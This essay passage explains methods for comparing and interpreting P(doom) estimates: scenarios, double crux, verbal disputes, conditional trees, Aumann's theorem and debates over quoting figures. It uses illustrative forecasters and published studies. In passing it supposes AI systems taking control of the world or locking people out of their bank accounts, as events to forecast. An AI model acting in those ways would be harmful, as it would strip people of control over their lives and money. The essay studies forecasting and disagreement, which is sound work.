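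### If the other person's scenario happens

For the fifth step, Nora and Viktor each write a page about the future they think most likely. In Nora's, AI takes over AI research in 2030 and can do every office job a year later. In Viktor's, it takes over research in 2032 but still needs years of practice in real offices, while governments use it to watch their citizens. CFAR similarly recommends that people who can't explain why they hold a belief describe what they think will happen and work back to their reasons.

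A written scenario shows the order of events and who does what, which a list of outcomes does not. But readers may mistake it for a firm prediction, as many readers of *AI 2027* did, and the details may make it seem more probable than it is.

Each of them then summarises the other's page until its writer is satisfied with the summary. Knowing an opponent's view well is hard. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI extinction. They asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the views of worried experts to stand in for those experts and choose questions. The experts did not find the chosen questions more informative than others. One question that the stand-ins had ranked in the bottom half came second among the experts' questions about 2030, though the stand-ins did better with questions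 about later decades. Even a good summary may not bring people closer to agreement, as the adversarial collaboration showed.

The two scenarios differ mainly in how soon AI can do office work after it takes over AI research. Nora and Viktor call it a "fast jump" if AI passes the office trial within two years.

| | Nora | Viktor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a fast jump | 60% | 10% |
| P(doom) if it happens | 30% | 38% |
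| P(doom) if it doesn't | 5% | 18% |

Both sets of answers come to 20%:

Nora: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

Viktor: 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 18% = 20%

Viktor worries little about misaligned AI because he doesn't expect Nora's scenario to come true. She had assumed that he trusted engineers to fix the problem, but he would be more worried than she is if her scenario did come true. In the slower future he expects, he is more than three times as worried as she is, because he thinks a government or a company would have time to take over with obedient AI.

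Such answers are easy to get wrong. Viktor had first written 25% for his P(doom) without a fast jump. That alone would contribute 0.9 × 25% = 22.5%, which is more than his total. McCaslin and colleagues report that the superforecasters and experts in their study often made this kind of mistake, so they checked the arithmetic during the survey and asked people to revise answers that didn't fit together.

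### Forecasts for the next two years, and bets

It is December 2026, so Nora and Viktor choose events that they can check at the end of 2028.

| By the end of 2028 | Nora | Viktor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People choose fewer than half of the experiments at a leading AI company for three months | 65% | 35% |
| The American economy grows by more than 5% in 2028 | 15% | 3% |
| AI systems lock more than 1% of some country's people out of their bank accounts for six months | 2% | 10% |

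Suppose a friend trusts Nora and Viktor equally. If the first event happens, the friend should favour Nora's view of AI by 65 to 35, or a little under two to one. If growth exceeds 5%, the odds should be five to one in her favour. If growth stays lower, the odds should shift only slightly towards Viktor, to 97 to 85, because both thought that was likely.

They could also bet. If each stakes $100 on the first event at even odds, Nora expects to gain 0.65 × $100 − 0.35 × $100 = $30. Viktor also expects to gain $30, so both should be happy to accept. Agreeing on terms forces them to write the question carefully, and the risk of losing money discourages them from exaggerating.

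A bet on doom itself works badly because Nora couldn't collect her winnings from Viktor after human extinction. Even a famous bet on AI may be uninformative about that risk. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. When McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters how much they would learn from the result about human extinction from AI, their answers implied that it would resolve about 0.27% of their uncertainty.

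### Double crux

Nora and Viktor can use "double crux", a technique that CFAR developed, to find out what would change their minds. It starts with a statement A that one person believes and the other rejects. They then look for another statement, B, that they also disagree about. B has to be a crux for both, which means that the person who believes A would give it up if B were false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B were true.

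Nora believes that misaligned AI is a greater danger than people who misuse obedient AI, and Viktor doesn't. If there is a fast jump, Viktor will come to agree with her. If AI takes over research and two years later still can't do office work, Nora will worry less about misaligned AI and more about dictators. Whether there will be a fast jump is therefore a double crux. It is also a more concrete question than which danger is greater, and they can watch for the jump.

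Sabien explains in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, that the goal is for both people to accept the same if-then statements, whether or not they come to agree about the claim they dispute. By that standard Nora and Viktor have succeeded, though they still disagree about what will happen.

The technique doesn't always find a single crux. CFAR's explanation mentions people who hold a belief for eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. No single discovery would change such a person's mind, and CFAR advises them to admit this and carry on as best they can. The technique also assumes that a crux either changes a person's mind or doesn't, while most evidence about AI will only shift a probability somewhat. The value-of-information calculations in the adversarial collaboration are a graded version of the same idea.

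Sabien concedes that double crux "has yet to receive formal study". One reader of the chapter saw another weakness after watching several people who knew no medicine use the method to argue about something like whether a surgeon was operating correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a surgery textbook. Nora and Viktor could make the same mistake if they argued about how quickly companies adopt new technology without looking up how long they took to adopt computers.

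### What they would do

Nora and Viktor each imagine having $100 million to spend on reducing the risk. Nora would put $70 million into alignment research, $10 million into legal limits on how governments and companies use AI, and $20 million into independent measurement of how much AI research AI is doing. Viktor would put $15 million into alignment research, $60 million into legal limits, and $25 million into measurement. They nearly agree on how much to spend on measurement, which makes sense because it would give early warning of a fast jump, and that is what they most want to know about.

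Asking about actions can also reveal agreement. One participant in an online debate about P(doom) describes an argument over free speech that made no progress until he listed the rules he wanted for social media and found that the other person wanted them too. Another participant objected that the policies people want follow from how they think AI will develop, so asking only about policies skips the more important disagreement. Nora and Viktor avoid that problem by asking about both policies and how AI will develop.

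They now know that they agree on the total probability of doom, roughly when AI will take over AI research, and how dangerous a fast jump would be. They disagree about whether to expect a fast jump, and therefore about which kind of doom to prevent.

### 5% and 35%

Freya says her P(doom) is 5% and Idris says his is 35%. They have argued about it for months. Yet when they each assign probabilities to a list of outcomes for the period to 2100, they write the same numbers.

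| Outcome | Freya | Idris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction | 5 | 5 |
| AI takes control for good, and people live comfortably | 30 | 30 |
| People keep control | 65 | 65 |

The distance is 0. Freya uses "doom" for the first row and Idris uses it for the first two.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because people disagree about what a word means. In an example he borrows from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its side, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

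Chalmers's "method of elimination" tests for such disputes:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two people still disagree about, and whose truth would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and can discuss that sentence. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

If two people arguing about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer stop using the word "murderer", they will still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But an argument about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute without the word "planet".

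If Freya and Idris stop using the word "doom", they agree on the probability of everything in their table. They may still disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI would be acceptable. If Freya would build the AI and Idris wouldn't, their dispute is partly about the word and partly about values. A distance of 0 can't rule this out, because it measures differences in what people expect, not in how much they mind each outcome.

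For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with numbered versions of the term. Nora and Viktor could use AGI₁ for AI that passes the office trial and AGI₂ for AI that takes over AI research. They might then disagree about how long AGI₁ will take to follow AGI₂, which is a better question than whether AGI₁ or AGI₂ is the real AGI.

Chalmers notes that agreement can be verbal too, when two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. The agreement on "AGI in 2032" was of this kind.

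The method may fail for concepts so basic that a language has no other way to express them. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who gave it up would still have moral disagreements but couldn't state them. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. People also can't set a word aside when something depends on its meaning. If a contract between two companies ends when one of them builds AGI, they have to settle what "AGI" means, even if they agree about everything a system can do.

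Chalmers supports the method with examples and argument, not experiments. The philosopher Daniel Cohnitz points out that some philosophers question whether people can always detect or resolve a merely verbal dispute by drawing distinctions. Still, the test takes only a few minutes, so two people lose little by trying it first.

### Conditional trees

Nora and Viktor chose a fast jump as their crux because it was the obvious difference between their scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find cruxes more systematically with "conditional trees". A conditional tree starts with a person's probability for some final outcome. It then branches on whether an event happens, and each branch ends with the person's new probability for the outcome. Nora's table above is a tree with one event. Larger trees add later events to each branch.

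Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants gave their probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. Most participants picked up the basics in ten minutes, and many experts said the exercise made them think in new ways.

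The team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI will cause human extinction, spent about a minute on each question, and the team selected thirteen for a longer survey. The team later tested two more questions from the interviews and popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

The superforecasters' answers show how much of their uncertainty about extinction they expected each question to resolve.

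| Question | Share of uncertainty resolved |
| --- | --- |
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an inadequate response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI lock many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning keep doubling every two years? | 1.68% |
| The most informative popular question, about whether OpenAI's alignment project succeeds | 0.28% |
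| The least informative popular questions, about AI making films and playing chess | 0.00% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few people that the difference could be due to chance. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because people there choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for clues about extinction. But it suggests that two forecasters who want to compare their views shouldn't just take the most popular question about AI.

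The superforecasters and eleven worried experts both ranked the question about AI locking people out highest among the questions for 2030. If AI did lock people out, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction by 13.4, and the experts would multiply theirs by 1.9. Applying those factors to each group's average estimate would raise the superforecasters' from 0.25% to about 3.4% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 32%.

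The groups disagreed about how the answers to other questions would affect their forecasts. The experts' most informative question was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070, which they expected to resolve nearly 15% of their uncertainty. The superforecasters expected it to resolve 0.37% of theirs. If experts in biology concluded by 2030 that a small group could eventually make a virus capable of causing extinction, the superforecasters would nearly double their estimates, while the experts would on average lower theirs by about a fifth.

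Only four to six experts answered each question, so these rankings are fragile. Much of the score for the question about locking people out came from one enthusiastic respondent, and for every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. The method also takes a lot of work. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate the questions afterwards.

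Two forecasters can interview each other for an hour, each write one or two questions, and compare how much the answer to each question would change their estimates.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Some people think that honest, rational people can't knowingly disagree, so swapping probabilities should be enough. They are usually thinking of a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

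A person's prior is their probability for an event before they receive any private information, and their posterior is their probability afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The theorem is that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

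The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Nora puts doom at p and Viktor puts it at q. Let M be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Nora's private information divides M into parts, and she can tell which part she is in. Her probability of doom must be p in every part, since otherwise Viktor couldn't be sure of it. If it is p in every part, it is also p across the whole of M:

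P(doom | M) = p

The same argument with Viktor's information gives

P(doom | M) = q

Because they have the same prior, P(doom | M) is the same number for both of them, so p = q.

Suppose that Nora and Viktor first exchanged their figures at a party. They didn't specify the event, and for AGI they had different events in mind. They probably don't have the same prior either. People have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information, according to Econlib's summary of an essay by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, and the adversarial collaboration suggests that people often wouldn't. Nora and Viktor's credences also weren't common knowledge, because hearing somebody say "20%" doesn't show that it is their considered and honest opinion. The speaker may have rounded it or repeated a friend's figure.

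Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows how far real conversations are from what Aumann's theorem describes. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Most people in Alice's place would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. If Alice and Bob met the theorem's conditions, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, because her figure would already reflect everything she knows. His new figure might be a little higher or lower, depending on what else he knows. To interpret her figure, Bob also has to know what figure she would have given if her evidence had been different.

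Aaronson found that the time it takes to reach agreement isn't the main obstacle to it, though he had suspected it was. Two people with a common prior need to exchange a number of bits proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of each other with high probability. Halving the gap they will tolerate makes the conversation four times as long, but its length doesn't depend on how much they know.

He therefore puts more weight on differences in priors, and asks where they come from. If Nora's prior differs from Viktor's because she had different friends or teachers, they might have had the same prior before meeting those people. If the difference goes back to their genes, she might wonder why she should trust hers over his. This is a good reason for her to take his opinion seriously, but it doesn't give them the same prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves related results that rely on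 calibration instead of a common prior. Calibration roughly means that things a person calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Forecasters can show that they are calibrated on questions that resolve every week, but not on human extinction.

Even if two people met all of Aumann's conditions, their agreement on a figure might not reflect everything they know between them. Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins, shows one to Nora and the other to Viktor, and asks each for the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, whichever side they see. Their figures are equal and can be common knowledge, but neither would learn anything about the other's coin however often they repeated them. If they told each other which side they saw, both would know whether the coins match.

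In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information will reach a shared figure if they keep announcing and revising their probabilities. They may base that figure on quite different information, and it may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing what they knew. They can also repeat the same conflicting figures for many rounds and then suddenly agree.

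Cases like the two coins are rare in their model, because you can usually work out what a person has seen from their exact probability. But people state their P(doom) as a round number like 20%, which could come from many different sets of evidence. In a LessWrong review of the paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the reviewer imagines getting stuck with "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing", and concludes that people have to share their observations and analysis as well as their probabilities.

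The exchange also doesn't show whether people reasoned well. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context.

### What the procedure can miss

Making a question easy to settle can change what it is about. Nora and Viktor's bank account question is a simplified version of one from *Conditional Trees*. An expert had described a future in which AI locks many people out of control of "their own destiny". To make this checkable, the team listed several events, any one of which would count. In one of them, AI systems prevent at least 1% of a country's population from using much of their money for a year. For comparison, the team mentions that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime. If an overly strict AI fraud filter had frozen those accounts for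 a year, and each had belonged to a different person, the answer would have been "yes", because more than 1% of the British population would have been affected.

Nora's office trial has the opposite problem. AI might be able to do every office job in 2031, but the event wouldn't happen until somebody ran an expensive trial and published the result. She and Viktor could ask three people they both trust to decide whether AI would pass, but then they would be forecasting those people's opinions, which caused trouble for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Questions that depend more on judgement can stay closer to what they care about, but are harder to settle. It seems sensible to use both kinds of question and to notice when the answers suggest different conclusions.

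Nora and Viktor also can't score their most important forecasts in time to use the results. By the end of 2028 they will know who did better on the three short-term questions, but not who was right about 2100. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which experts' forecasts up to 25 years ahead were better than simple extrapolation on some types of question, though much less accurate than their forecasts for the first two years. Nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate.

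Nora and Viktor can at least check whether they change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the questions for 2030 resolve. If AI takes over research in 2030 and still can't do office work in 2032, Nora has committed to a P(doom) of about 5%, unless she has learned something else. If she still says 20%, the fast jump was not the main reason for her worry.

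Finally, their list of outcomes may be too short. Nora gives 3 points to a future in which misaligned AI takes control and people survive, and Viktor gives it 2, so the row adds only half a point to the distance between them. If Nora imagines these people living in comfort and Viktor imagines them in misery, splitting the row in two would raise its contribution to 2.5 and the total distance to 59. Both also put 5 points on "anything else", but they may have entirely different outcomes in mind. Adding rows can reveal more of these differences, but a finite list can't rule out further ones.

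## Should people go on quoting these figures?

Nora and Viktor needed eight steps and a lot of arithmetic to find out where they disagreed. People on a podcast or at a dinner party have about a minute, which is enough time to say "20%" but not to go through those steps. Several people who take the danger from AI seriously would like others to stop quoting these figures.

The case against quoting these figures mixes the complaint that the event is undefined with the complaint that nobody has evidence that could support a number. A better definition answers only the first. "AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by the end of 2100" is about as clear as such a forecast can be, yet someone could understand it perfectly and have no good reason to give it a probability of 5% rather than 0.05%. "Nice weather tomorrow" has the opposite problem, because forecasters have plenty of data but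 don't know what you would call nice.

### Ambiguity, rhetoric and badges

Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, advises people who want to reduce the risk to drop the term entirely. He points out that it has different meanings, and that arguments about each depend on different questions. An argument about the next ten years might depend on whether language models can become AGI, while one about what happens after AGI might depend on how quickly it turns into superintelligence or how hard superintelligence is to align.

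He also thinks the term persuades nobody. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of extinction by AI odd, so they tend to reject both when they hear them together. People who warned about climate change and nuclear war made plenty of estimates but mostly kept them in academic work. King would tell the public that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", and would get people used to probabilities by using them for harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party.

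A reader objected that people could answer the line about gambling by saying that all technologies are risky and we are still alive. The reader saw no way to rebut that without using probabilities. King replied that the opponent would then have been the one to bring them up. King calls his post "complete speculation", and neither he nor the reader cites evidence on which wording persuades more people.

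King's last complaint is that some people give a high P(doom) to show that they belong to a group, and that their opponents dismiss them all as "doomers". The reader who objected to the line about gambling also thought that believing AI may well kill everyone sets people apart far more than the term "P(doom)" does. That is probably true in the eyes of outsiders. But if people win their friends' approval by giving a high number, the number partly reflects loyalty, and changing the term wouldn't fix that.

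### One bit of information

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, regularly asks guests for their P(doom). He concedes that the answer may reveal only whether a guest's figure is between 10% and 90%. That is about one bit of information, as much as you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More than a third of his guests don't give a figure in that range, because they either reject such probabilities or say something like 0.1%. Shapira considers this bit unusually important because guests' views on policy often follow from it.

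His estimate of one bit is about right. If a third of guests fall outside the range, the average information in an answer is

−⅓ × log₂(⅓) − ⅔ × log₂(⅔) ≈ 0.92 bits

If 95% of the people in a room fall inside the 10–90% range, the average information gained by asking whether someone does drops to 0.29 bits. Shapira accepts this, and says that if nearly everyone agreed on 10–90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. The question is therefore more useful to ask strangers than colleagues.

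His best example comes from a debate about banning superintelligence (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*, 2025). Tegmark, an MIT professor, wants a ban until there is strong public support for development and a consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes a ban. Tegmark put his P(doom) above 90%, which is odds of at least 9 to 1, and Ball put his below 0.1%, which is odds of at most 1 to 999. To reach Tegmark's figure, Ball would need evidence at least about 9,000 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Shapira thinks these answers explain most of their disagreement about policy.

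They may explain less than he thinks. Different definitions of doom could account for part of the gap, as they did in the adversarial collaboration. People may also choose a figure to suit a policy they already favour. We can't infer what someone wants done from a figure inside the range. In *Varieties of doom* (2025), the pseudonymous writer jdp recalls sometimes giving 12% in private, and rejects the idea that anything over 10% determines how a person should act.

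A follow-up question can add a lot to a P(doom) figure. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Shapira asks Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for his P(doom). Harms says he "kind of" hates it as a meme, partly because he thinks it is fatalistic. When pressed, he gives a figure above 80% and probably below 95%, assuming the world stays on its current path. Shapira's own figure is only 50%, because he has already averaged in the possibility of a pause.

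They may hardly disagree. Suppose Shapira puts doom at 85% if companies charge ahead and 5% if they pause, and thinks charging ahead is 56% likely:

0.56 × 85% + 0.44 × 5% ≈ 50%

Harms and Shapira took less than a minute to discover that their figures rested on different assumptions. Readers could not have learned this from a list with "Harms 80–95%, Shapira 50%".

### Words instead of numbers

People who stop using numbers have to use words instead, and "I'm worried about AI" leaves out the probability as well as the event, the horizon and the condition. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Ezra Karger for 80,000 Hours, she pointed out that someone who calls AI risk "high" could mean 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%. One participant in an online debate about P(doom) described cheerful AI safety researchers who call the risk "high", as a climate scientist might. When asked for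 a number, some of them reveal that they think they and their children will probably be killed.

Critics answer that "20%" sounds precise, so listeners don't think to ask what the speaker means, as they would with an obviously vague phrase. Sherman Kent's experience counts against this, since his colleagues discovered how differently they understood "a serious possibility" only when he asked them for odds.

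Numbers can mislead too, but they also make misunderstandings easier to notice. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that 15% is about a thousand times too high for them to call it techno-optimism. They think experts are turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But if Khan had just said "optimist", nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor's own limit, which works out at roughly 0.015%, is also much clearer than the word.

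Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, defends the use of numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In her example, one person puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Readers can tell from these changes that the attack surprised the first person much more than the second.

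The example contains a mistake. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand alone adds one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the first person's original figure. They could consistently rise to one in 10,000 at most. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if she had written "negligible" and "rather worrying".

Karger argues that published forecasts help public debate too. Discussions of AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but people seldom say how large they think it is. If experts' forecasts are published, people can say that they are much less worried than those experts and explain why. Karger, who is also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares this to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have followed since the 1960s. His team spent about six months defining the events in its tournament,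 and its definition of an AI catastrophe ran to about three pages.

That thoroughly answers the complaint that "doom" is undefined. But even with precise definitions, Karger can't check extinction forecasts against outcomes, as economists can with inflation forecasts by looking up last year's figure.

### Can evidence support a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using the results. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing open AI models would have to explain to them why the risk justified it, and citing a forecast of 10% wouldn't explain that.

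They see three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate your risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones happen. Physics then tells them how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
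- **Track record.** People might trust a forecaster's unexplained judgement because it has been good before. But in the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a 12% chance of extinction from AI, at least a hundred times the figure from a superforecaster at the 25th.

They also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below a floor of ε = 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only one forecast in a hundred, and each of those errors costs very little. Under a scoring rule based on logarithms, the average cost is proportional to ε². The number of forecasts needed to detect a cost that small is of the order of

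(1/ε²)² = 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, it is 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

However, this calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures the difference in their skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule, and only about a thousand of those would involve events with a probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred rare events are therefore enough to catch a forecaster who grossly exaggerates rare risks. People could still doubt whether skill at forecasting those events carries over to extinction by AI, which resembles none of them, so the argument about track records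 depends on the argument about past cases.

Hickman replies that a forecast can be useful without an obvious set of past cases to base it on. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, about two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecasters did well, but one success proves little, and they could watch an army gather at the border. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, but they doubt that AI researchers will ever see anything as informative as that troop buildup.

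Their scepticism also applies to their own position. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They answered that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. This is a political principle rather than a claim about probability, and someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone without permission would put the burden on the companies.

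How much the unreliability matters depends on its size. A 10% estimate is odds of 1 to 9, so if the odds are wrong by a factor of ten either way, the probability could be anywhere from 1.1% (1 to 90) to 53% (10 to 9). One reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that an error of this size means any figure might as well be "0–100%", but another pointed out that probabilities don't scale that way. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe on that scale would justify drastic action, so a tenfold error needn't change the decision. Their main claim is that the estimates could be too high by a far larger factor, and nobody has shown that they couldn't.

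Karger agrees with them that policymakers need reasons. He says policymakers find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who explain what is driving events. American intelligence agencies ran their own crowd forecasts, which were accurate, but made little use of them, partly for this reason.

### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky also wants people to stop trading P(doom)s. In 2008 he advised against using non-numerical reasoning to produce what look like numerical probabilities, because "numbers should come from numbers". He suggests instead asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction, and he accepts "nothing" as an answer.

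Tegmark and Ball could both answer this question briefly, and their answers would show what each wants a government to do, which readers can only guess from a P(doom) figure. The question also helps with a problem that one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised, which is that a government needs to know how far a policy would change the risk. The overall risk of an asteroid impact already takes into account that people would try to deflect a large asteroid on course for Earth, so a low figure isn't a reason not to try. Researchers can at least estimate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, but they have no such baseline for AI, because companies already work on control in order to sell products that do what customers want.

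But Yudkowsky's question is also unclear. Critics asked whose policy he means, since it could be a treaty, an American regulation or a decision by the heads of the leading laboratories. Several different policies might each work, in which case none would be both necessary and sufficient. The word "prevent" also implies that a policy either stops extinction or doesn't. One critic compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next fifty years.

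A defender answered that if you ask how to fix a door, "replace the hinge" is a good reply, and nobody needs the probability that it will work. But people have a lot of experience fixing doors, and no comparable experience reducing the risk from AI. Two people who both recommend a treaty may disagree about whether it would cut the risk to 1% or to 40%, and they would have to ask each other for a probability of extinction to find out. Yudkowsky's question is therefore more useful when people also give a number.

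### Naming the event and asking for the evidence

The easiest fix is to keep the number and replace the word "doom". A reader of King's post recommends naming the outcome the speaker has in mind, such as extinction or AI takeover. Another participant in the debate also dislikes the ambiguity of P(doom), but thinks it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without ever estimating it. They find it even more useful to estimate that risk for each set of precautions people might adopt.

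"What's your probability of AI takeover by 2050?" takes hardly longer to ask than "What's your P(doom)?" The word "takeover" still needs defining, since Paul Christiano's definition excludes outcomes that others include. The more specific question also doesn't fix the lack of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting things people can check, such as AI's economic effects, but a checkable event may not be the one that matters. They agreed, for example, with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but didn't think it meant much because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

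Asking what changed someone's mind reveals more about the evidence than asking for their P(doom). In his conversation with Shapira, Harms says that people who want to understand how the world works should ignore his final probability and ask for his likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly his evidence favours one conclusion over another. Suppose someone starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of AI causing human extinction, then studies a new alignment technique and moves to 9 to 1. Their P(doom) is still 90%, but the evidence they found favours survival by a factor of 11.

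A woman who starts at 50% and averages her figure with his will go up to 70%. If she instead accepts his evidence, and hasn't already taken it into account, her odds of extinction fall from 1:1 to 1:11, a probability of about 8%. But the factor of 11 is his judgement. In the adversarial collaboration, the same test result would have made some worried participants more worried and another much less worried. She should ask him how the technique works before she uses his figure.
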